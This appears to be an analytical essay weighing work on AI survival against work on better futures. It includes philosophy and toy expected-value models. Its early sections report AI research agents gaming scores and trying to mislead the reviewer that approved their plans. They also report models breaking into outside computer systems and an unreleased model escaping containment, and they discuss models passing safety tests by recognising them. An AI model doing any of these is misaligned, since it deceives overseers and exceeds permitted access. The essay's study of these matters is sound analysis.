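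In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents can do alignment research. Chen and Kirchner work at Anthropic and Wen at UC Berkeley. They picked ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

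For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, receive a score, and try again. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. It combined three to five tests and was zero if the model failed to improve on any one of them. The agents never saw the test questions and couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

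For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a further test hidden from the agents. The methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the audits in which another AI tried to provoke it over several turns of conversation. But some improvements were partial. In the sycophancy runs that Chen and colleagues used to check which parts of their system mattered, the full system closed 23% to 29% of the gap.

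The agents also did better than people. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human. Chen and colleagues don't consider the comparison fair, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it.

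This result would be unsurprising in an easy world. The same is true in a middle world, where people can solve at least part of the problem, because failures that somebody has already named and measured are presumably the easiest to fix. Even in a hopeless world it would be fairly likely, since Yudkowsky and Soares expect methods to work on weak systems and fail on powerful ones. Suppose, as a guess, that its chance was 95% in easy worlds, 90% in middle worlds and 70% in hopeless ones. The probability of a hopeless world would then fall from 50% to 43%, but the ratio of easy to middle worlds would rise only from 0.67 to 0.70, and the advantage of flourishing work would stay at about 12.

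One part of the study is closer to the situation that the argument for hopelessness describes, because the agent was aligning a model slightly more capable than itself. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and over 50 attempts, it got the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples.

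That sounds like an easy world, where a little work does nearly as much as a lot. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the same kind of audit score that Chen and colleagues then reported, so the result is weaker evidence than the tests on unseen questions. The capability gap was also tiny, since Sonnet 5 scores 156 on an index from the research group Epoch AI and the early Opus 4.8 scored 158. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about systems that exceed their overseers by far more.

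Chen and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their work. Agents have no test to optimize for when a failure is so new or rare that nobody has built one. When agents optimized for only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Some failures may appear only when a model works for days, which makes each experiment slow. Alignment could therefore fall behind capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

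Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. None of the cheating affected the methods the study reported. The agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, though, and more determined cheating might have gone undetected.

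Pachocki is less hopeful about how far this kind of work will go. He thinks AI will probably help with alignment and monitoring, but not fast enough to match the gains it could bring in training more capable models, which he thinks could come very rapidly as soon as 2027. He also expects methods for checking alignment to work less well as models get better at detecting tests. He and Chen and colleagues could both be right, because agents might fix known failures within hours while unknown ones accumulate in models that have learned to behave well during tests.

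### A withdrawn model and other incidents

In September 2026 OpenAI halted the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. In the preceding months, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, mostly during tests of the models' hacking skills.

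The withdrawal is stronger evidence against easy worlds than Chen and colleagues' results are for them. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to make the model reliable, plenty of money and some of the field's best researchers, and it still wasn't satisfied. This outcome is less likely if alignment succeeds by default. If the outcome were half as likely in easy worlds as in middle ones, the advantage of flourishing work would fall to about 8, as in the earlier calculation.

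Half may be too low, because a cautious company could withdraw a flawed model even in an easy world. The company's next models would be more informative than the withdrawal. If a few weeks of extra training make the next version stay within its instructions, the fault will look like an ordinary defect. If the same problem returns in each new model and takes more work to remove each time, middle or hopeless worlds become more likely.

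The break-ins are harder to interpret. Most of these models had instructions to attack computers, and some reached real targets because the tests were set up badly. Meta, for instance, blamed a "misconfiguration" that gave its model access to the internet. A model that is told to attack and hits the wrong target may be careless rather than hostile. The incidents were also rare in Anthropic's tests, where a review of 141,000 runs found three affected organisations. That rate may reassure someone who believes in alignment by default, but Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a single failure by a superintelligence would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

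### What the pauses changed

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

The same month, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that spending more on safety was no longer enough and that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him saying that no incident had prompted the delay. *OpenAI and Anthropic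 Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work, would move over 100 more, and would extend the delay if security hadn't improved enough by January.

A pause isn't direct evidence about how hard alignment is, because companies pause in response to warnings, and warnings can occur in any of the three worlds. When an incident leads to a pause, anyone who has already updated on the incident would be counting it twice if they took the pause as further evidence that alignment is hard. Anthropic's delay doesn't raise this double-counting problem, but it mostly reflects what Amodei already believed.

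Two leading companies have slowed down voluntarily within a few months, although Colbourn's critics often say that competition makes it impossible to stop. This makes it somewhat more plausible that governments could get all the companies to slow down together.

The pauses did not necessarily improve humanity's chances by much. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group modelled the same delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The two claims are compatible, because Amodei is describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back relative to its rivals, while Lifland is estimating when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its competitors are free to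 carry on.

Suppose, for illustration, that an extra year before dangerous AI would raise the chance of survival in middle worlds by five percentage points, and that shorter delays help in proportion. Three days would then add only about 0.04 points in those worlds, or about 0.01 points overall if middle worlds have a probability of 0.3. Amodei has also proposed a law that would stop companies, for 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable new model to develop its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, which would add about 0.25 points overall on the same assumptions. Neither measure would help in a world where alignment is hopeless, unless it led to a much longer stop.

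Some commenters on StanislavKrym's post doubted that the delay was real. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training a set of models and would have turned to refining them anyway. Another replied that, after such a public promise, someone inside the company would probably reveal it if the delay were fake. A third, RogerDearnaley, explained why a company might slow down but refuse to stop. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly and a 60% chance when a rival does, a good outcome becomes less likely if Anthropic alone stops. On his numbers, at least 20 percentage points of the chance of survival depend on who builds it, so this defence of racing works only for someone who believes that middle worlds are common.

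Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, and OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over the future. These promises could prevent catastrophe if alignment is hopeless, but only if the companies recognise that in time. Even if alignment is hopeless, it might look easy until very capable systems exist, because weaker systems would be easy to correct either way.

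### Results that would separate the worlds

More fixes for known failures in present models won't provide much evidence about which of the three kinds of world we are in, because we would expect such fixes in all three. Researchers would learn more by varying the amount of alignment work, or the difference in ability between the overseer and the model, and measuring how the results change.

| Experiment | Easy world | Middle world | Hopeless world |
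|---|---|---|---|
| Give copies of one capable model very different amounts of alignment training, then test for failures that nobody trained against | Both copies do well | The copy with more training does much better | Both do badly, or both pass by recognising the test |
| Have weaker and weaker overseers align the same strong model | Simple methods keep working | Methods stop working, but new research restores them | Methods stop working, and years of research don't restore them |
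| Compare successive models before any alignment training | Later models behave as well as earlier ones, or better | Later models behave worse, but training corrects them | Later models behave worse, and training only hides it |

The comparison between training amounts matters most for the choice between alignment and flourishing, because it directly measures whether effort makes a difference. Chen and colleagues' work on Opus 4.8 comes close to this, comparing a version given 2,400 examples of extra training with one given Anthropic's full process. A better test would use failures that neither team knew about and repeat the comparison on each new generation of models. If the benefit of extra training shrank towards zero while behaviour stayed good, that would be evidence for easy worlds and strengthen the case for flourishing work. If the benefit grew, that would be evidence for middle worlds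 and strengthen the case for survival work.

Hopeless worlds are the hardest to identify. When a method fails, we could be in a hopeless world or in a middle world that needs more research, and only a long series of failures, or a proof that the problem has no solution, could show which. Good results don't rule out a hopeless world either, because a model that could recognise every test would pass there too. The direct test would be to build a superintelligence and see what it does, but nobody could try again if it went badly.

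## How much better surviving futures could be

The case for flourishing work depends on F, the share of the best feasible future that humanity can expect to achieve if it survives. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put F below 1%. Some of the arguments in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) raised his estimate to close to 10%, and after examining them further he settled on 5% to 10%.

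A future with an F that low need not be bleak. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* cautions that a future can be worth a tiny fraction of the best feasible one without being barren or hollow. Our own world with all harm and pain removed might be an example.

### Value that grows with resources

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) measure the value of a future by comparing it with gambles. A future is worth less than half as much as the best feasible one if a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best feasible one.

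On a linear view, value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is roughly linear because twice the resources can support twice as many happy people. Our descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, assuming nobody else used the other galaxies well.

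A civilisation that reached every galaxy might still use them badly. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources are probably far better than nearly all the others. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations are similarly skewed, with a few cases accounting for much of the total. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about what people could do with a galaxy. In Tremlett's symposium, John also worried that all of the value might lie in the extremes, and called this possibility "Power Laws of Value".

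How low this makes F depends on the power law. Suppose a civilisation picks one use of resources at random and applies it everywhere, and the chance that a use is worth more than x units is 1/x. (This example is invented.) Half of all uses are then worth less than 2 units, while one in 10,000 is worth more than 10,000 units, which is the cut-off for the best feasible future. Counting anything above the cut-off as 10,000, the average is

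1 + ln(10,000) ≈ 10.2

so F is about 0.1%. If the chance were 1/x² instead, the cut-off would be 100 units, the average about 2, and F about 2%. Someone could therefore accept John's power laws and still think his estimate of 0.0001% was thousands of times too low.

### Several things to get right

F can also be low without a power law if a good future requires getting many things right at once. A rich and free society might treat digital minds as property. It might instead give them votes and let them outnumber everyone else, which would be a disaster if something about human values is especially important. Filling space with blissful beings who know nothing and love nobody would waste almost everything if knowledge and friendship matter in themselves, but not doing so would waste almost everything if only pleasure matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that often no option is safe on most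 reasonable moral views.

They model this by treating the value of a future as a product of independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, each averaging 0.5, the expected value is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

A future that scores 0.9 on all five factors is worth 0.59, but one that scores 1 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth is worth 0.05. Three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034. F is measured as a share of the value of the best feasible future, which is about 0.64 in this model, so F is about 5%, at the bottom of MacAskill's range. About 0.6% of futures are mostly great.

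The result depends on multiplying the factors. If they were added instead, so that extra happiness could make up for missing freedom, F would be about 55%. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication with the example of people whose lives go well except for chronic pain or severe depression. They argue that these people's wellbeing is much closer to the typical person's than to the luckiest person's. This is plausible for one life, but less clear for a civilisation of many societies, where some could get right what others got wrong.

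The result also depends on the five factors being independent. If one underlying trait, such as how wisely a civilisation makes decisions, set them all to the same level, the expected value would be 1/6 and F about 17%. Improving that trait would be unusually valuable. Raising one factor from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the future 20% better, whereas raising all five makes it about two and a half times as good.

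### If value has an upper limit

MacAskill gave the symposium an example that makes a low F hard to believe. In what he called "common-sense eutopia", a very large and very happy population can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War is over, science is complete, and Earth is a natural paradise. But the society never leaves the solar system, and it ends when the Sun does, in about five billion years.

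Humanity could affect about 10²² stars. On a linear view, common-sense eutopia is therefore worth less than a gamble with a 1 in 10²² chance of an ideal society around all of them and a near-certainty of extinction. MacAskill thought this implication was wild and the most serious problem for classical utilitarianism. Even when the probabilities aren't tiny, he thought such trades could be problematic. His example was giving up common-sense eutopia for a 10% chance of one 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction, a gamble that is twice as good on a linear view.

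If value has an upper limit, a good ordinary future may already be near it. With an 80% chance of survival and an F of 80%, survival and flourishing would be equally large problems. With an F of 90%, survival would be more than twice as large a problem as flourishing.

John thought it would be weird if having, say, 10¹² people were great but adding more contributed nothing. Manheim suggested that value might have a limit because identical lives may add less than different ones. Mogensen pointed out that the limit could be so high that ordinary futures fall far short of it. MacAskill replied that people who believe in a limit do so because of intuitions about cases like common-sense eutopia, so they should set it low enough for that society to be more than halfway to it.

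He called views on which value diminishes "really problematic" too, and said he had no positive view that he was excited about. One difficulty is that such views make F high only if the limit applies to the difference that humanity makes. If it applies to the whole universe, which probably contains vast numbers of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small a part of the total that value is effectively linear.

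The view must also combine good and bad things in the right way. Suppose that g solar systems of common-sense eutopia have a value of g ÷ (g + 1), so that one is worth 50% of the maximum, and that bad things count against the total by the same formula. A civilisation fills 10²² solar systems, and in ten of them life is as bad as eutopia is good. If we apply the limit to goods and bads separately, the future is worth about

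1 − 10 ÷ 11 ≈ 9%

of the maximum, because of ten systems out of 10²². If we subtract the bads from the goods before applying the limit, the future is worth nearly 100%. But then a million galaxies of misery that exactly cancel a million galaxies of happiness are as good as extinction, and adding a single solar system of eutopia lifts the total to 50%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a mostly great future is easy to reach only under a narrow range of moral views. But the narrowness of that range doesn't determine how much credence those views deserve, and someone who finds the 10²² gamble absurd could reasonably give them a lot.

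Such a person might still have to act as if F were low. Suppose they give equal credence to three views, on which a common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 of the best feasible future. The simple average is 53%, but it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that in the 1920s, when astronomers found that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, this method would have cut the influence of the unbounded view on ordinary choices by a factor of a billion. They find it more plausible that the unbounded view has more at stake. If the gap counts 1,000 times as much on that view, the average falls to

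(0.1 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 1,002 ≈ 0.17%

They don't draw strong conclusions from this, since other ways of comparing the views give other answers.

### Whether people would find the best futures

An outcome can be a tiny fraction of what is possible and still be likely if people aim for it. Hardly any ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but engineers build aeroplanes all the time. Forethought therefore asks whether most people with power would arrive at the correct moral view and act on it. A surprising number of people who read its drafts thought that even a global dictator would do so under good conditions.

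Several things support that hope. Over the last few centuries, many societies have come to agree about slavery, democracy and the status of women. According to *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, the philosopher Michael Smith takes the record of past moral debate as good evidence that reasonable people converge. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual and logical mistakes, which cause much of today's disagreement. People millions of times richer than we are might run out of things to buy for themselves, and would then spend most of their money on doing good even if they only weakly wanted to.

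Forethought doubts that any of this is enough. Some past agreement came from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after the US government pushed it to, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Victims of past injustices could protest, but chickens can't, and neither could digital minds whose designers made them enjoy servitude. Wealth hasn't made people very generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Advice helps only people who want it. Bentham's Bulldog notes that nobody sought moral advice before building the first factory farm, and he doubts that the world would listen if a superintelligent AI condemned eating meat.

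Forethought's main argument is about the nature of morality. If there are objective moral truths, people are more likely to agree on them, but the truths may be so alien that nobody wants to act on them. If believing these truths automatically motivated people to act on them, some would avoid learning them. If there are no objective truths, the views people reach after reflection depend on where they started and how they chose to reflect. Two people who both became classical utilitarians could still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

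That last disagreement is disastrous only if the best experiences are vastly better than the next best. On a bounded view, each of them might lose very little from it. So pessimism about convergence adds little to the case for a low F unless the argument about resources already holds.

Forethought recommends acting mostly as if the values of humans, aliens and AIs would broadly converge, because people can achieve more in worlds where they do. This reasoning resembles the lost-worlds argument, and it responds to the concern that you should seek power for yourself if others' values won't converge on yours. Without convergence, a person who holds a billionth of all power and increases it a hundredfold might gain a millionth of the value of the best future. With convergence, 80% survival and an F of 10%, raising F by just over one part in a million would gain as much.

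Forethought thinks a life's work could achieve more than that, but the comparison leaves out how likely each case is. If the chance of convergence were only 10%, the person would have to raise F by about 11 parts in a million to match power-seeking. That may still be feasible, and there are other reasons not to seek power.

MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes. He opposes aiming at a particular ideal now because he thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like.

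### Trade between people with different values

If only some people find the correct view, they might still get most of what they want by bargaining. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges after which both sides think the world is better or that they have met their moral obligations more fully. In Forethought's example, people with ordinary values could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and leave every other galaxy to total utilitarians, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

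Trade can help even when values conflict directly. *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of animal welfarists who want to eliminate suffering wild animals and deep ecologists who want to keep nature diverse. With an even chance of winning outright, each side could expect 50% of what it wanted. If they instead removed the 60% of suffering animals that the ecologists would miss least and kept some copies of the rest, each side might get about 60% for certain.

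People with different linear views have less to offer each other. Each wants every galaxy, and the best use for one is probably nearly worthless to the other. Forethought guesses that for every person with altruistic preferences at the time of bargaining, about ten will have linear preferences of some kind, such as wanting endless copies of themselves. If everyone without linear preferences trades away their distant galaxies for little in return, the altruists would end up with about a tenth of the total. That would limit F to about 10% on a linear view, even if all the altruists agreed. If only half of them held the correct view, the limit would be 5%. Forethought doesn't derive its estimate this way, but the numbers match.

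Bargaining also allows threats. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who do care hand over resources. If people used 1% of all resources to carry out threats, and bad things weighed ten times as much as good ones, about a tenth of the value would be lost. If bad things weighed 100 times as much, all of it would be lost. Trade could also fail without threats, for instance if a few people held all the power and none of them had the correct view, or if a majority banned the things that a minority valued most.

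### The worlds that survival work saves

The worlds that survival work saves may be worse than average. Forethought credits this argument to Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved*. In the earlier example, well-run worlds (F of 19%, 2% risk) and badly run worlds (F of 1%, 38% risk) were equally likely. The rescued worlds had an average F of only 1.9%.

This assumes that preventing a catastrophe leaves the world as badly run as before. That might be true of stockpiling protective equipment. But some preventive work, such as teaching governments to notice dangers early and to cooperate, could turn a badly run world into a well-run one.

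Suppose such work shifts one percentage point of probability from badly run worlds to well-run ones. The overall risk falls by 0.36 points, and the expected value of the future rises by

0.01 × (0.98 × 0.19 − 0.62 × 0.01) = 0.0018

A stockpile that reduced the overall risk by the same amount, with the same proportional reduction in both kinds of world, would gain only about 0.00007. The work on governments is about 26 times as valuable, although the two look equal if judged only by S.

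The argument therefore doesn't apply to survival work that makes a civilisation wiser, but nearly all of that work's advantage comes from raising F. If it lowered the risk in those worlds from 38% to 2% and left F at 1%, the gain would be only 0.000036, a fiftieth as much. This counts against judging projects by S alone, and in favour of survival projects that also improve how people make decisions.

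### Views on which happy people add no value

The discussion so far has assumed that adding happy people makes the future better. St Jules denies this, and Mogensen argued against him in the symposium by comparing four outcomes. The numbers are levels of welfare, and a negative number means a life not worth living.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | Never exists | Never exists |
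| B | 5 | Never exists | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | Never exists |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | Never exists |

B and C are equally good, because they contain the same number of people at the same welfare levels. C and D contain exactly the same people, and D has at least as much total welfare. (Mogensen says it has more, but both add up to 9, and the argument works either way.) So D is at least as good as B, and if B is better than A, D must be too. But D only adds a happy person to A, and on St Jules's view that doesn't make an outcome better. He would therefore have to deny that B is better than A, even though B avoids a miserable life and adds two good ones, and Mogensen finds that absurd.

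Lukas Gloor rejected the comparison between C and D. He thinks we should prefer D if those people already exist, but that either choice is defensible if planners are still deciding whom to create. St Jules was inclined to doubt that there is a single ranking of outcomes. If either is right, it is hard to say what F measures, because no ranking holds in every situation.

For someone who still holds such a view, the comparison depends on which version they hold. On strict versions, work on flourishing benefits no particular future person, as MacAskill told St Jules. Survival work then comes first because it saves people alive today.

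The wider versions that St Jules mentioned, which favour happier people over less happy ones, instead support improving the future. Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, extinction would cost 8 billion people 40 years of life each, and survival would lead to 10 trillion descendants. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would save 3.2 billion years of life in expectation. A flourishing project with a 1% chance of improving every descendant's life by as much as an extra year would be worth 80 billion years, or 25 times as much.

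### Views that give more weight to suffering

In a footnote, MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering should count perhaps four to ten times as much as good things such as happiness. He also expects suffering to be less common than missed chances to create something good, so he suspects that pursuing the best futures matters more than preventing astronomical suffering. John ranks the prevention of suffering low for a similar reason, but he is uneasy about it because maximising suffering sounds awful to him, while maximising pleasure leaves him fairly cold.

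The weight can change the sign of F. Suppose that 5% of a future's resources produce suffering and the rest produce happiness, with equal intensity. The table shows this future's value and the value it would have if people halved the suffering and used the freed resources to produce happiness.

| Weight on suffering | Value with 5% suffering | Value with 2.5% suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
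| 10 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 100 | −4.05 | −1.53 |

At a weight of 10, halving the suffering improves the future by more than half. At a weight of 100, the future is worse than extinction, so raising the chance of survival does harm, while reducing suffering still helps. People with such views have a strong reason to improve surviving futures, but not to gamble on making them superb.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options that show how far this can go. A cautious option offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious one offers a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If value is linear and the worst future is as bad as the best is good, the ambitious option is worth 0.6 and the cautious one 0.05. If value has an upper limit and the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as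 the best is good, the cautious option is worth 0.77 and the ambitious one about −999. (Both calculations treat the dystopia as the worst feasible future.)

On these views, preventing an AI takeover is different from preventing extinction. A pandemic that killed everybody would also end the risk of humans spreading suffering through space. But a misaligned AI might itself spread through space and cause suffering there, so someone who doubted the value of biosecurity could still support alignment.

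### If other civilisations would use the resources

The comparison also changes if aliens would eventually settle the galaxies that humanity left empty. Suppose they would reach 80% of them and use them 90% as well as our descendants would. They would then recover 72% of the value that human extinction seemed to destroy. With an F of 10%, the resources would produce the following value, as a share of the best feasible future:

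| What happens | Value |
|---|---|
| Humanity survives and settles the galaxies | 0.10 |
| Humans die out and aliens settle most of the galaxies | 0.072 |
| A misaligned AI fills the galaxies with worthless structures | 0 |

Preventing a deadly pandemic now gains 0.028 instead of 0.1, so biosecurity loses almost three-quarters of its long-term value. Preventing the AI takeover still gains 0.1, because the AI would keep the aliens out too. Raising F by one point gains as much as before whenever humanity survives. Work on flourishing therefore becomes more attractive relative to preventing extinction, but not relative to alignment.

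The numbers are invented, and nobody has observed another civilisation. If the odds of aliens taking our place are roughly even, as Forethought estimates, preventing the pandemic would gain 0.064, about two-thirds of the original value.

If aliens exist, pessimists could also do useful work in worlds where alignment is hopeless. If people couldn't stop a misaligned AI from taking over, but could make it less likely to expand into space, they would preserve up to 0.072 in value for aliens. On these assumptions, that is nearly three-quarters of the value that solving alignment would have achieved. This work would matter most in the worlds that the lost-worlds argument leaves out.

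## Whether improving the future can wait

Even if surviving futures fall far short of the best ones, the work of improving them may be able to wait. Extinction is irreversible, whereas a civilisation that survives can keep improving for as long as it lasts, with more knowledge and wealth than people have today. Colbourn therefore wants to get humanity out of danger first and work out the other issues afterwards. People who work on alignment sometimes add that science has often solved problems that looked hard. Once nobody could destroy the world with AI tomorrow, humanity could take as long as it needed before committing itself to anything.

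Colbourn asked why surviving now would mean losing the better future forever. John had an answer in Tremlett's symposium. In his toy model, the default future if we survive is a thousandth as good as the best one. That default is whatever our descendants produce if we leave the matter to them. John had therefore already assumed that they won't put things right, and Colbourn's question challenges that assumption.

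The same is true of F in general, because it already includes any improvements later generations make. Being able to leave improvements to them is a reason to think F is high, but someone who accepts MacAskill's 5% to 10% has already concluded that later generations will mostly fail.

Suppose the future is worth 90% of the best feasible one if later generations put things right and 5% if they don't, and the chance of survival is 80%. A survival project raises that chance by one percentage point. An early flourishing project adds one percentage point of value, but only to the futures that nobody later corrects. (All of these numbers are invented.)

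| Chance that later generations put things right | F | Gain from the survival project | Gain from the early flourishing project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 0.0014 | 0.0072 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 0.0048 | 0.0040 |
| 90% | 81.5% | 0.0082 | 0.0008 |

A higher chance that later generations will put things right strengthens the case for survival work, because it makes survival worth more and early improvements less likely to matter. The two projects are equally good when that chance is about 45%.

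A donor who cares about flourishing could also save the money and spend it later. Early and late spending both help only if humanity survives, so the chance of survival makes no difference to the timing. Let g be how many times as much good the money would do later, and let w be the chance, given survival, that events settle the matter before then. Waiting is better if

g × (1 − w) > 1

For example, if advice from superintelligent AI made later work five times as effective, waiting would be better unless w was above 80%. But w differs between projects. Countries may find it easier to agree on fair rules for dividing up space while none of them knows who will get there first, and the first laws on digital minds may set precedents that are hard to change.

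### Whether people or AI could seize power first

MacAskill told Colbourn that deferral often works but not always. For example, he said that AI able to help people take over the world will probably arrive before AI able to take over by itself. Some people already have a lot of power and would need only some strategic help, whereas an AI would start with almost no power. A small group might therefore seize control while everyone else was still concentrating on misaligned AI.

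Colbourn didn't think the first danger would come meaningfully earlier. He argued that an AI that could do the work of a military superpower could also do most AI research, so superintelligence might follow within a few months. The people who had seized power would then lose it to the AI unless they stopped all further development, and he expected them to be too hubristic or complacent to do so. When asked whether this disagreement was about forecasts rather than ethics, he agreed that much of the debate depends on how AI develops, including what it is most ethical to work on.

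A few months could be long enough for a coup, so the length of the gap seems to matter less than whether alignment succeeds at the end of it. If alignment fails, Colbourn is right that it hardly matters who was in charge before. If it succeeds, the AI may keep obeying the people who seized power, and they may never lose it. Colbourn's answer therefore applies mostly to worlds where work to improve human futures was already worth nothing.

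His pessimism still affects how much preventing a coup is worth. Suppose a coup happens in 20% of surviving worlds and lowers the value of the future from 10% of the best to 2%. If the chance of survival is 10%, preventing every coup gains

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.0016

which is as much as raising the chance of survival to about 11.9%. If the chance of survival is 80%, preventing every coup is worth as much as raising it to about 95%.

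The case for deferral is also stronger if humanity survives through a moratorium, as Colbourn hopes. A moratorium would hold back both AI that could seize power alone and AI that could help people seize it, leaving time to work on other problems. If humanity instead survives because a company quickly builds an aligned superintelligence, there may be very little time between the end of the danger and the decisions that shape everything afterwards.

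### How a lock-in could happen

MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) takes its definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards. The world can keep changing after that. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might change many times, but which country won could still affect what people should expect from the distant future.

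In the symposium, MacAskill named two routes to lock-in this century, one of which is through institutions that AGI enforces. A dominant government could write a constitution, train an AGI to understand and enforce it, and make every military and police machine obey. It could store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single accident would destroy it, and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to the Supreme Court summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. Two rival countries could also bind each other permanently by treaty if each could verify that the other's machines would obey it.

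Such a system could also remove some of the usual causes of political change. A dictator who could upload his mind, or train an AI to imitate him closely, could fill the government and the army with copies of himself that could outlive him. A regime that designed its citizens' preferences wouldn't need to watch them for signs of rebellion.

All this assumes that the government can make an AGI do what it wants, so this kind of lock-in is most likely in worlds where alignment succeeds, which are the worlds where flourishing work matters. Advocates of deferral who assume that solving alignment would give humanity plenty of time may be overlooking this.

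MacAskill's other route is space settlement, if star systems turn out to be easier to defend than to attack. An attacker would have to hit targets light-years away. Forethought adds that defenders could surround themselves with protective dust clouds or threaten to destroy the resources the attacker wanted. The first division of the stars might then last indefinitely. Nearly everything would stay with the most powerful groups at the time if the stars were allocated first come, first served, or with the richest if governments auctioned them.

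This could happen soon after AI begins to speed up technological progress. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. It is much less certain that defenders would have the advantage. Castles protected their owners until attackers developed better weapons, so a permanent division of space would probably require a stage at which nobody can invent anything that changes the balance between attack and defense.

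Control could also start out temporary and become permanent. A government that was secure for 10 years could use them to make itself secure for another 20, and then for another 40, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come before anyone has the technology for permanent control. But the government's chances of surviving each period have to improve over time. Thirty periods, each twice as long as the last, would add up to more than 10 billion years, and a government with a 90% chance of surviving each one would have only a 4% chance of surviving them all. At 99% per period, it would have a 74% chance.

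### Whether early improvements would last

Mogensen raised a different objection in Tremlett's symposium. Extinction is permanent, but values and institutions are much less stable, so he thought it natural to worry that later events would erase the effects of attempts to improve them. The main exception would be a lock-in. He asked MacAskill whether the case for better futures depends on significant confidence that a lock-in will happen soon.

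The expected long-term value of a reform depends heavily on when a lock-in makes it permanent. Suppose a reform has a 50% chance of being reversed in each century before the lock-in. If the lock-in comes after one century, the reform keeps half of its expected long-term value, but if the lock-in comes after ten, the reform keeps less than 0.1%.

MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. He also thought that changes made today matter mainly through a "billiards dynamic", in which they affect a later lock-in. For instance, a law on the rights of digital minds might matter in a million years only because it influenced the constitution that an AGI later enforced. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he said that the answer depends a lot on what "lock-in" means and that he hadn't thought about it much.

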